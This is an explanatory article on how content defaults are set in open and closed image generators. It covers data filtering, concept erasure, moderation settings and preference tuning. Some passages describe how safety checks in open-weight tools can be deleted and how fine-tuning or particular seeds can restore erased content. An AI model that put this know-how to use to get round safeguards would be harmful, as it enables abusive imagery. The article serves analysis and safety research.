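# Who sets content defaults in open and closed image generation models

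## What a content default is and where it can be set

An AI image generator turns a written request, sometimes along with an existing picture, into a new picture. A content default is what the generator permits, refuses or shows unless somebody changes it. In mid-2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refused requests to undress a person in a photograph (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) found that most of the popular image editors on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, complied with such a request.

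The two groups of tools work in much the same way internally, but different people control them. OpenAI and Google run their models on their own computers, with their own checks. The editing tools on Hugging Face run models that anyone can download, and whoever put each tool online decided whether to include any checks.

### How an image generator works

Generation begins with the prompt, the text that the user types. A text encoder, which is a trained neural network, converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and the main network uses those numbers to guide the image it generates. Working directly on pixels would be slow, since even a small colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 values. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes the usual remedy, in which an image encoder shrinks pictures to an eighth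 of their width and height, the main network works on the shrunken version, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

Most widely used open models generate pictures by diffusion. In training, the developer adds random noise to a real picture and has the network predict the noise. After enough training, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. The encoded prompt guides each step. Many newer models use a closely related method called flow matching, in which the developer mixes a sample of noise, x₀, with a real picture, x₁, as x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, where t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all picture). The network learns the direction x₁ − x₀, which leads straight from the noise to the picture, and it needs fewer steps because the path is straighter.

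The main alternative is autoregressive generation. The system treats a picture as a sequence of tokens, small visual pieces from a fixed list, and predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 used diffusion, but OpenAI (2025) described the image generator it later built into ChatGPT as autoregressive. Some systems combine the two, using an autoregressive part to plan the picture and a diffusion part to render it.

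For content defaults, the choice between these methods matters less than what they have in common. In both, training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until the pictures it produces resemble the training pictures. Neither method stores a list of things that may or may not appear. If someone asks for "a kitchen", the system draws one of the kitchens that its training made likely. Even an ordinary setting can shift the result. Wu and colleagues note that turning up the guidance scale, which strengthens the prompt's influence, makes the pictures follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

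A finished product adds more software around the network. A language model may rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. An input filter may check the request, and an output filter may check the picture before the user sees it. Outsiders must partly guess how much of this software a closed product contains because its maker, as Wu and colleagues put it, will "publish almost nothing" about how it works. They hypothesize that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 run a loop in which one component plans the picture, another draws it, a third inspects it and a fourth directs corrections, all before the user sees anything. If they are right, a user who gets an odd picture has little chance of telling which component was responsible. With an open model, an investigator can remove one component at a time and see how the picture changes.

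### Closed models, open weights and what people build on them

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or licensed partners, because the developer has not published the weights. Anyone who accepts an open-weight model's licence can download, run and alter its weights. Stable Diffusion is the best-known early example of an open-weight model.

The base model is the model as its original developer released it, including any refinement after the main training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of images, such as a few thousand drawings in one style. The result can be saved as a checkpoint, a complete set of weights that replaces the original, or as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that stores only the change and that other users load on top of a base model. One base model can therefore have many fine-tuned versions with quite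 different defaults, so an open-weight model's name is a weaker guide to what it will draw than newcomers tend to assume.

A closed model has no independently developed derivatives, and its developer can also withdraw it. According to OpenAI's developer reference pages, the company retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on May 12, 2026 and shut down gpt-image-1 on October 23. Anyone whose product relied on those models had to move to a newer one and accept its defaults. Nobody can withdraw a checkpoint once it has been downloaded, so artists who depend on it can keep using it even if its developer regrets the release.

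A closed developer's decisions also affect many images at once. OpenAI says people create more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and the related models it offers to developers, according to a September 2026 report in The Next Web.

### Permission defaults and stylistic defaults

Content defaults come in two kinds. A permission default determines which requests the system fulfils or refuses. A stylistic default determines details the prompt leaves unspecified, such as a person's looks or the style of the picture.

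A test that the Guardian published on October 1, 2026 contains an example of each. The reporter, Johana Bhuiyan, gave several AI assistants an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), ChatGPT removed the hijab on request but refused to remove a woman's dress. This is an example of a permission default, which sorts requests into allowed and disallowed.

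Gemini, by contrast, refused to remove the hijab, on the grounds that it could not take clothing or head coverings off people without their consent. Bhuiyan then asked it to make the woman look more "western", and it returned a picture of her with her hair uncovered. The word "western" does not specify what a woman wears on her head, so Gemini filled in that detail with a stylistic default.

The Gemini case also shows why studying refusals alone is a mistake. The stylistic default made the same edit that the permission default had just blocked. A rule against removing head coverings will not prevent this if the system applies the rule only to requests that mention head coverings.

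The test shows that ChatGPT and Gemini can do these things, but not how often, because one reporter made only a handful of requests and image systems do not always respond the same way twice. The chatbots' explanations are less reliable evidence. ChatGPT's explanation to Bhuiyan was that removing a hijab changes a head covering, whereas removing a dress would expose the body. SmarterArticles concludes from such answers that the companies' systems block edits that would expose skin. That conclusion fits the behaviour, but a chatbot's account of its own refusal is generated text, and it may not match the rule that OpenAI wrote or the filter that blocked the request.

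### Who can change a default, and at what cost

A default differs from a hard limit in that somebody can change it. Very few restrictions on image models are hard limits for everybody, so it is useful to ask who can change a given restriction and what changing it would require.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's image models can adjust a moderation setting. It is "auto" by default, and the only alternative is "low", which OpenAI describes as less restrictive. Developers can therefore loosen the filter a little for free, but they can't turn it off. One developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in a post called *API Issue*, that the system still rejected requests at "low" that went through in ChatGPT. The filtering that remains at "low" is a hard limit for customers, but for OpenAI it is still a default, which the company can change whenever it revises its policy or retrains its filter.

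The effort needed to change a default is different for an open-weight model. If a tool checks each finished picture for nudity and shows an error message instead when it finds some, a person running the tool on their own computer can delete the check from the code. This takes a few minutes for anyone who can read the code, but it achieves little if the model never learned to draw the forbidden subject. The person then needs to fine-tune the model, which requires suitable pictures, a decent graphics card and some patience, or find a checkpoint from somebody who has already done so. Training a new base model on different data would be the most thorough change, but only well-funded organisations can afford it.

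Laws and licences also make changing a default riskier for people who have something to lose, though they don't make it technically impossible.

The table lists the places where someone can set a default, roughly in the order they take effect, and who controls each one.

| Place | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | The original developer, for the base model; fine-tuners choose the pictures they add |
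| Further training | The developer | The original developer first, then anyone with the weights and the hardware |
| Prompt rewriting | The developer; a company that builds on the service can also rewrite prompts before sending them | Whoever writes or runs the software around the model |
| Input and output filters | The developer, which may let business customers loosen them within bounds | Whoever runs the model: the maker of a hosted tool, or the user |
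| Licence or terms of use | The developer, which can also suspend accounts | The original developer writes the licence but cannot easily see who breaks it |
| Hosting site | The developer or a licensed partner | Model hubs such as Hugging Face and Civitai, which decide what files and tools to carry |
| User's own software | Little beyond the prompt and the settings on offer | The user, who picks the checkpoint, the add-ons and the filters, if any |

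In a closed model, one company controls almost every point where a content default can be set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how the company filters the training data, has a language model screen each request before the image model receives it, and has a separate monitor inspect the image model's inputs and outputs. A single owner can design these layers to work together, so that the check on the finished image catches what the data filter missed. Single ownership also means that a user who disagrees with a refusal has nobody else to turn to within that service.

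The people who set defaults in open models are mostly strangers to one another, and those who come later can often undo what earlier ones did. ComfyUI, a popular free program for running open models, displays the process as a diagram of connected boxes that the user can add, remove and rewire. One box loads the checkpoint, for example, and another encodes the prompt. The original developer still has influence. People who never touch the settings get whatever the base model does, and everyone else starts from it, so the developer's choices determine which changes are easy and which are laborious.

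### Degrees of openness

Actual releases do not divide cleanly into "open" and "closed", although the table and the discussion so far rely on that simplification. For example, Nvidia's first text-to-image model, which Faisal (2026) covered in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*, is open in some respects and closed in others.

Nvidia published the model on Hugging Face in late November 2026. The package contains the weights, the component that converts pictures to and from tokens, and the code for running them. With these files, a person can run the model and, given the means, retrain it. But they can't tell from reading the weights why the model draws a certain kind of face. Unless the developer also publishes or describes the training images, they have to generate pictures and infer the cause. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data, which is one reason "open-weight"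 is a better term for them than "open-source".

Nvidia's licence allows only non-commercial research and evaluation, so a design studio may not use the model for client work. Ant Group released an image model in the same week under the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use. The licences don't affect which images the models can generate, but the difference between them matters a lot to a business. It matters much less to a hobbyist at home, whom Nvidia is unlikely to notice.

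Developers can also restrict who gets the files. In a gated download, the hub releases them only after the visitor accepts certain terms or, in stricter cases, after the developer approves a request. Nvidia did not gate its download. A gate gives the developer a record of who took the model, and perhaps a chance to turn some people away, but it controls only downloads from the hub. Anyone who has the files can copy them for others, whether or not the terms allow it.

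A release may also leave out the system around the model. Nvidia's best test scores came from a larger framework that routes requests, checks results and repairs weak pictures, in some configurations with help from OpenAI's GPT-6. Nvidia has not released that framework, though Faisal reports that it intends to. Someone who downloads the generator today therefore gets neither the full system that earned those scores nor any defaults the framework would have added.

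Hardware further limits who can run the model. The weights take up about 133 gigabytes, and Nvidia's reference setup uses four H100 data-centre processors. Many open models are far smaller, but most people could use an open model of this size only if somebody else ran it for them.

Hosted tools do this. Hugging Face calls its version Spaces, which are web pages where a visitor can run a model without installing anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin counted 1.5 million of them in July 2026. Not everything on the site is open source, as Nvidia's licence shows, although *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says it is and contrasts the site with closed platforms such as ChatGPT and Gemini on that basis. The contrast also obscures how little control a Space gives its users. A visitor types a prompt and gets a picture or an error message. The maker of the Space chose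 the model and decided whether to filter the results, and Hugging Face can take the page down. While on that page, the visitor has about as much say over the defaults as a ChatGPT user. Unlike a ChatGPT user, though, they can often copy the tool or download the model and run it under their own rules, if they have the skill and a powerful enough machine.

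## Removing content from the model itself: data filtering and concept erasure

Some content defaults are in the model's weights, so editing the surrounding software can't change them. Developers set these defaults by filtering unwanted images out of the training data or by concept erasure, which is further training that makes a finished model stop producing a chosen subject or style. Every copy of the weights includes these defaults.

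### How a data filter works

Training sets for image models contain hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, too many for people to look through. The developer therefore trains a classifier, a separate network that scores each picture on how likely it is to be, for example, pornographic. The developer sets a threshold and removes every picture that scores above it. The image model trains on the remaining pictures, so it learns little about the kind of content that was removed.

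No classifier separates explicit pictures from harmless ones perfectly, so the choice of threshold matters. In an invented example, a set of a million pictures contains 10,000 explicit ones. With a low threshold, the filter might remove 99 percent of the explicit pictures (9,900) but also 4 percent of the harmless ones (39,600). With a high threshold, it might remove only 0.1 percent of the harmless pictures (990) but miss 3,000 explicit ones. The share of explicit pictures that the filter catches is called its recall, and the share of removed pictures that are explicit is called its precision.

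When filtering DALL·E 2's training data, OpenAI prioritized catching unwanted images over avoiding false alarms. According to its 2022 account, the company defined two categories, sexual content and graphic violence, and gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each. It then improved its classifiers by having people label the images the classifiers were most likely to get wrong. Labellers looked for false alarms among images flagged by a deliberately oversensitive version. To find misses, OpenAI searched the dataset for images similar to explicit ones that the classifiers tended to pass.

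The final filter removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of those images broke none of OpenAI's rules. The company accepted the loss because training a model on more data later is much easier than removing what it has already learned.

### How the DALL·E 2 filter removed women

OpenAI tested the filter by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material on request, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it generated images of men almost exclusively, while the unfiltered copy generated some women, though fewer than men.

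OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. Either would make the filter discard more pictures of women. The captions allowed a rough check. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by only 6 percent. A decision about a permission default had unintentionally changed a stylistic default.

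The company's remedy was to make some of the surviving pictures count for more. Its explanation uses a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog, and the developer can restore the balance by doubling the weight of each dog picture in training. To do this without listing every affected subject by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It then gave each picture the weight

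w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

where each P is the classifier's estimated probability. A picture with an 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" came back to within about 1 percent of their original levels.

Reweighting only restores the balance of the original data, in which chief executives were already mostly men. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its data filters. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. A closed developer can loosen a data filter with less risk because it also filters the model's inputs and outputs.

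### Stable Diffusion's nudity filter

Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion's weights, so it could not rely on output filters. The first version included one for explicit images, but users could easily disable it. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company filtered the training data instead.

Stability AI filtered the dataset with a detector from LAION, the nonprofit that had compiled it. The detector gives each picture a score from 0 to 1, called p_unsafe, and Stability AI set the threshold at 0.1, which meant dropping many pictures that the detector rated as probably harmless. Microsoft describes the threshold as "conservative" in its catalogue entry for the model.

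Even this strict filter removed only part of the nudity. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests through two versions of the model. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the pictures from version 1.4 and 417 of those from version 2.0.

Some users complained that people had become harder to generate. Stability AI conceded in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". It released version 2.1 only weeks after 2.0, with the threshold raised to 0.98 so that the filter dropped only pictures the detector flagged with near certainty. According to the model card on Hugging Face, Stability AI made 2.1 by training the existing 2.0 models further on the less filtered data,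 for 220,000 steps in the case of the smaller one. OpenAI had preferred to filter too much because further training can add missing content more easily than it can remove what a model has already learned.

Users also blamed Stability AI for a removal it had not made. When prompts asking for the style of Greg Rutkowski, a game artist who had objected to the copying of artists' styles, no longer gave the expected results, users assumed that the company had taken artists out of the training data. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told The Verge that it had not (cited in Fortune, 2022). The Decoder reports that he attributed the change to a new text encoder, which interpreted prompts differently. He defended the removal of nudity, saying that users could fine-tune the model themselves and that a single model should not combine nudity with images of children.

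A similar argument followed the release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. Users posted images of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies, errors that the technology news site 404 Media said had largely been solved by then. Some users blamed the removal of adult content from the training data, according to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024). Stability AI admitted that the release had fallen short, and The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3* mentions trouble with certain poses, including people lying on grass. The users' theory is plausible, given what the company had said about version 2.0, but nobody has established the cause, and other faults in training can also produce bad pictures of bodies.

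### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, is an index of links and captions for some 5.8 billion online images, which developers download themselves. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the index linked to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* puts the total at more than 3,000 suspected instances, about a third of them confirmed.

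Even the suspected instances amount to about one image in two million. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group nevertheless thought they probably influenced what AI tools could produce, and that they compounded the abuse of victims who appeared in the data repeatedly. LAION took the dataset down at once. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, it then worked with the Stanford group and with anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain, and eight months later released a cleaned version with thousands of links removed. Anyone training a new model can use the cleaned version, but it doesn't change models already trained on the old one or the copies of those models on people's computers.

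Even if a developer removes known abuse images, a model can still combine things it learned separately, a problem Mostaque's remark touched on. A developer might therefore try to keep all images of children out of the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested this approach with a harmless stand-in for the abusive content and found that it gave limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. The filtered models were also worse at depicting children in legitimate pictures.

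### How much filtering achieves

Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of a filter, because the models also differ in size, design and training. To avoid this problem, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the data. Friedrich works partly at Black Forest Labs, which develops the Flux image models and supplied some of the computing power for the study.

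At full scale, each training set had about eight million images, of which an automatic classifier labeled between 0 and 9.6 percent unsafe. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate and self-harm. The researchers then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them chosen to elicit unsafe pictures. The share of unsafe pictures was 16.6 percent for the model trained on no unsafe images, 20.6 percent at 1.2 percent unsafe data, 25.5 percent at 5 percent and 26.4 percent at 9.6 percent. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of each model's pictures were unsafe, regardless of how much unsafe data it was trained on.

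The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6 percent unsafe output when mixed into eight million images and 26.2 percent when mixed into one million. A developer who doubles the size of a dataset can therefore keep the risk the same by filtering out the same fraction of unsafe images, without catching every additional one.

The rate of unsafe outputs was still 16.6 percent after the filter had removed every image it flagged. To test whether the filter had missed some unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues dropped every image that any of four classifiers flagged. This removed another 14.7 percent of the pool but lowered the rate only to 13.6 percent. Most of the remainder seems to come from the model's ability to combine individually harmless parts into an unsafe picture. Swapping in a text encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings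 lowered the rate from 16.6 to 9.6 percent, so part of the problem lies in how the system encodes the prompt.

Filtering also works better on some subjects than on others. Nudity and sexual content depended most strongly on the amount of unsafe training data, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to it. This is probably because a model has to learn what a naked body looks like, but whether a scene humiliates someone depends on how ordinary elements are combined. Developers also appear to filter selectively. Across 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, the researchers found that the overall unsafe rate rose by about six points a year while nudity stayed flat.

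Friedrich and colleagues measured no loss of picture quality from filtering, but their standard filter removed only 1.2 percent of the images. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) withheld far more. They treated 869 of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet photo collection as forbidden and trained a model on the other 131, all related to dogs. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical comparison of generated and real pictures in which lower is better, was 10.72, compared with 7.92 for the model trained on everything. Removing a picture of a gun also removes an example of light, shadow and a hand holding something. The two results are compatible, and the Stable Diffusion 2.0 episode probably lies somewhere between them. An overall quality score can also hide a failure with one subject, such as people lying down.

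Sundara Rajan and colleagues propose a way to remove forbidden subjects from a model while keeping what else it learned from pictures of them. They split parts of the network into branches, then train one branch on the forbidden identities and a shared branch on everything else in the pictures. In a small test with handwritten digits, they allowed 0 to 4 and forbade 5 to 9, and only the forbidden digits appeared in thick strokes in the training data. With the forbidden branch detached, the model could draw a thick 3, which was not in its training data, but not a 7. On ImageNet, the method brought the quality score back to 8.35, and a classifier recognised practically none of the forbidden subjects. However, the developer has to know before training what it wants to remove, and has to train the model this way from the start.

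### Concept erasure

Developers often discover a problem after training, when retraining the model would be very expensive. Gandikota and colleagues estimate that retraining on filtered data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 hours of processor time. Their much cheaper alternative, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept to remove and 1,000 small training updates.

ESD exploits the way a diffusion model uses its prompt. At every step, the model's noise prediction with the prompt differs from its prediction without one. That difference pulls the picture towards whatever the prompt describes. ESD trains the model to move in the opposite direction. The training target is:

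ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

- ε is the model's prediction of the noise.
- x_t is the partly denoised picture at step t.
- c is the text naming the concept, such as "Van Gogh".
- θ* stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, and θ for the new weights in training.
- η (eta) sets how strongly the training pushes away from the concept.

The bracket is the difference between the original model's prediction with the prompt "Van Gogh" and its prediction with no prompt. The target is the prediction with no prompt minus η times this difference. With η = 0, the new model would learn to make the same prediction with or without the name. With η = 1, it learns to shift its prediction as far away from Van Gogh as the original shifted towards him. The frozen original supplies the target, so the developer doesn't need to collect any pictures.

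The developer also chooses which weights to change. Training only the layers where text enters the network removes a style when the prompt names it and leaves similar styles mostly unchanged, so this method suits removing a particular artist's style. Training the other layers is better suited to removing nudity, because it weakens the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts. ESD reduced that number to 134, compared with 417 for the retrained version 2.0. ESD also made the model worse at imitating specific artists. Thirteen participants rated how likely it was that a picture came from a given artist, from 1 to 5. Imitations by the original model averaged 3.21, slightly higher than real works by similar artists, and imitations after erasure averaged 1.12.

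Erasing one subject also makes the model worse at drawing others. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and tested whether a classifier could recognise what the model drew. On average, recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent, and recognition of the other nine fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Erasing the French horn brought the others down to 49.4 percent. Churches mostly remained recognisable after being erased, because the model sometimes left off only the crosses. Strengthening the erasure by raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83 to 92 percent, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7 to 34 percent.

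Researchers have since produced many other methods. *eval-unlearn* (2026), a benchmark, sorts them into three families: training the model further, as in ESD; calculating new weights directly in a single step; and steering the image during generation. Only the first two change the weights. Steering is done by the software around the model, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

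Erasure can also fail by chance. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that some random starting noise causes a model to generate the supposedly removed concept. Nearly 1,000 of 4,000 test images still contained it, even though the prompts were not designed to bypass the erasure.

The ease of erasure has political consequences too. If removing a subject takes little more than its name, a company or government can remove a protest symbol as easily as pornography. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns of such censorship and of accidental harm to artistic and educational work. Users may never learn that a subject was removed, because the model returns a picture of something else instead of the refusal a filter would return.

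### What survives further training

People often fine-tune open models, usually to add a style or a character, and this alone can undo part of a concept erasure. Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users could not circumvent erasure even with access to the weights, but later measurements contradict that claim.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, removed guns from Stable Diffusion with several methods and then fine-tuned each model on a few pictures of an unrelated subject. After erasure with one of these methods, ESD, guns still appeared at a rate of 2 percent. Fine-tuning raised that rate to 24 percent with one common technique, and to 6 and 10 percent with two others. Another erasure method started at 8 percent but never rose above 14, so a strong result at release is a poor guide to how long the erasure will last. On one of two sets of adversarial prompts,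 however, ESD performed better after the fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues traced the recovery to certain attention heads, the components that relate parts of the prompt and the picture to one another. These heads barely change during ordinary fine-tuning, and after an erasure they tend to drift back towards their original behaviour. The researchers therefore left them untouched and erased the concept elsewhere in the network. With their method, SHACE, the rate rose only from 0 to 6 percent, compared with 34 percent for the same training without the protection.

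Fine-tuning can also weaken the effect of data filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a small collection of attractive pictures, all of which their four classifiers judged safe, and the rate of unsafe outputs rose in every model. They suspect that fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic, and therefore better at generating all kinds of pictures, including unsafe ones.

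| Treatment | Measure | Before fine-tuning | After harmless fine-tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe training images | Unsafe pictures, mostly from adversarial prompts | 16.6% | 25.3% | Friedrich and colleagues |
| 9.6% unsafe training images | Same | 26.4% | About 32% | Friedrich and colleagues |
| Guns erased with ESD | Guns still appearing | 2% | Up to 24% | Li and colleagues |
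| Guns erased with SHACE | Same | 0% | Up to 6% | Li and colleagues |

The two studies used different models and counted different things, so the table doesn't show which approach lasts longer. Filtering kept most of its relative advantage, with the gap between the cleanest and dirtiest models narrowing from 9.8 to 6.9 points. There is also reason to expect filtering to last longer, because an erased model may retain much of what it learned about the concept, whereas a model trained on filtered data would still have to learn it.

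Neither data filtering nor concept erasure offers much assurance against someone who sets out to restore the content. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) found that erased concepts can return after light further training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no existing erasure method, including their own, has a general guarantee against deliberate relearning. The 2025 study of filtering children out of training data likewise concluded that fine-tuning can reintroduce a concept even if the filter was perfect.

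Outsiders can train a closed model to restore removed content only if its developer lets them, so this is less of a risk for closed developers. When a developer publishes its model's weights, filtering and erasure are the only technical controls that stay with the model. They slow down people who want the removed content but do not reliably stop them.

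## What appears when the prompt does not say: preference tuning and prompt rewriting

Filtering and erasure remove subjects from a model, but users mostly notice its defaults, such as the breed of dog and the weather it produces for "a dog in a park". Developers adjust these defaults in two main ways after the main training. In preference tuning, they train the model towards images that human raters prefer, or that a model predicting their ratings scores highly. In prompt rewriting, they change the user's request without changing the model.

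### From votes to a reward model

Preference tuning starts with pairs of pictures. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected them through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two generated pictures and picked the better one or declared a tie. The app kept replacing the rejected picture with a new one until the user changed the prompt. The training data for their experiments contained 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 people.

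The next step is to train a reward model, a network that predicts which picture people would pick. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on their data, gives each picture a score r for a given prompt. The difference between two scores translates into a probability:

P(picture 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two images with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an image's chance to 73 percent. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

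PickScore was 70.5 percent accurate on new comparisons, against 68 percent for human experts and 56.8 percent for random guessing. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and didn't know what the user had in mind, so the result mostly shows how hard it is to guess a stranger's taste. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose the more attractive picture, sometimes over one that matched the prompt better.

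A developer can use a reward model without retraining anything, by generating several pictures and showing the user the one with the highest score. The developer can also use it for reinforcement learning, in which the image model generates pictures, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. Lee, Millon and colleagues report in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that the image-generation company Krea combined four reward models for its Krea 2 models. These cover general attractiveness, prompt following, legible text, and structural errors. Krea added the last one because optimising only for attractiveness and prompt following could produce pictures that looked fine at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs.

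### Training on the pairs directly

Diffusion-DPO, a method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the generator on the pairs themselves. (DPO stands for direct preference optimization.) The developer takes a preferred and a rejected picture for the same prompt, adds noise to both, and measures how well the model predicts that noise compared with a frozen copy of the original. Better predictions for a picture mean that the model is more likely to generate pictures like it. With two shorthand terms, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻, the loss that Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) restate in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* is:

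L(θ) = −E[ log σ( −β T ω_t (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) ) ]

Δ⁺ = ‖ε⁺ − ε_θ(x_t⁺, t, c)‖² − ‖ε⁺ − ε_ref(x_t⁺, t, c)‖²

Δ⁻ = ‖ε⁻ − ε_θ(x_t⁻, t, c)‖² − ‖ε⁻ − ε_ref(x_t⁻, t, c)‖²

- θ stands for the weights in training, and "ref" marks the frozen original.
- c is the prompt, t is the noise step and T is the total number of steps.
- ε⁺ and ε⁻ are the noise that the developer added to the preferred and the rejected picture.
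- x_t⁺ and x_t⁻ are the two noisy pictures at step t.
- ε_θ and ε_ref are the two models' predictions of that noise.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared size of the prediction error.
- ω_t sets how much each noise step counts.
- β sets how closely training holds the model to the original. A higher β means smaller changes.
- σ is the function 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same one that turns scores into probabilities.
- E is the average over pairs, noise steps and random noise.

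Suppose both errors start at 0.50 and β T ω_t equals 10. The loss is then −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the error on the preferred picture falls to 0.45 and the error on the rejected one rises to 0.55, Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ is −0.10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

However, the loss falls by the same amount if both errors rise, the preferred one to 0.60 and the rejected one to 0.70, because it depends only on the difference between them. When Lee and colleagues ran into this problem, their model became less likely to generate either picture, at different rates, and drifted so far from its earlier training that its images had visible artifacts. They changed the loss to limit the drift.

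Jiang and colleagues propose keeping the original model and adjusting how much the tuned one influences its output. At each step, they take the original's prediction and add w times the difference between the tuned model's prediction and the original's. At w = 0 the user gets the untuned model, and higher values apply more of the raters' taste. This would let users adjust a default that is normally built into the weights, but only if their software offers the setting.

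### Whose taste it is

Pick-a-Pic's raters were volunteers recruited through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit who wanted pictures for their own use. The app asked them only which picture they preferred. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) used annotators with no special training in art, and also set no fixed standard because preference is subjective.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), a later version, selected annotators and their ratings more strictly. Annotators had to match the answers of a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then compared each pair for aesthetics, fit with the prompt and overall coherence. The researchers kept only the pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95 percent, and also trained on choices that Midjourney users had made on Discord. Krea collects its human ratings in house,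 from people who know its model's weaknesses.

None of these groups is a representative sample of the people who will use the finished models. Even a representative sample wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer would still be averaging conflicting tastes.

In an invented example, half the raters love grainy photographs and half love woodcuts. Neither group minds a smooth, bright portrait. Using the formula for turning scores into probabilities, give each group's favourite a score of 2, the other group's favourite −2 and the portrait 0.5:

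| Comparison | Photograph lovers | Woodcut lovers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the photograph over the woodcut | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| Choose the photograph over the portrait | 82% | 8% | 45% |
| Choose the woodcut over the portrait | 8% | 82% | 45% |

The two groups' preferences cancel out, so a reward model learns to score the photograph and the woodcut equally. The portrait beats each by 55 to 45, although it is nobody's favourite. Reinforcement learning then magnifies this small lead, so a generator that only maximises the score will produce smooth portraits nearly every time rather than 55 percent of the time.

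Requiring more agreement among raters doesn't help the photograph or the woodcut. A strict threshold like HPSv3's would discard all three comparisons, and the reward model would learn only from pairs on which both groups agreed.

### FLUX.1 Krea and the choice of one taste

Krea responded to this problem by deliberately choosing a particular aesthetic. The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* dates the resulting model's release to July 31, 2025. Krea developed it with Black Forest Labs, which published the weights and called the model "opinionated" in its announcement, *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*. The two companies wanted to get rid of the "AI look", a combination of oversaturated colour, overly smooth skin and blurred backgrounds.

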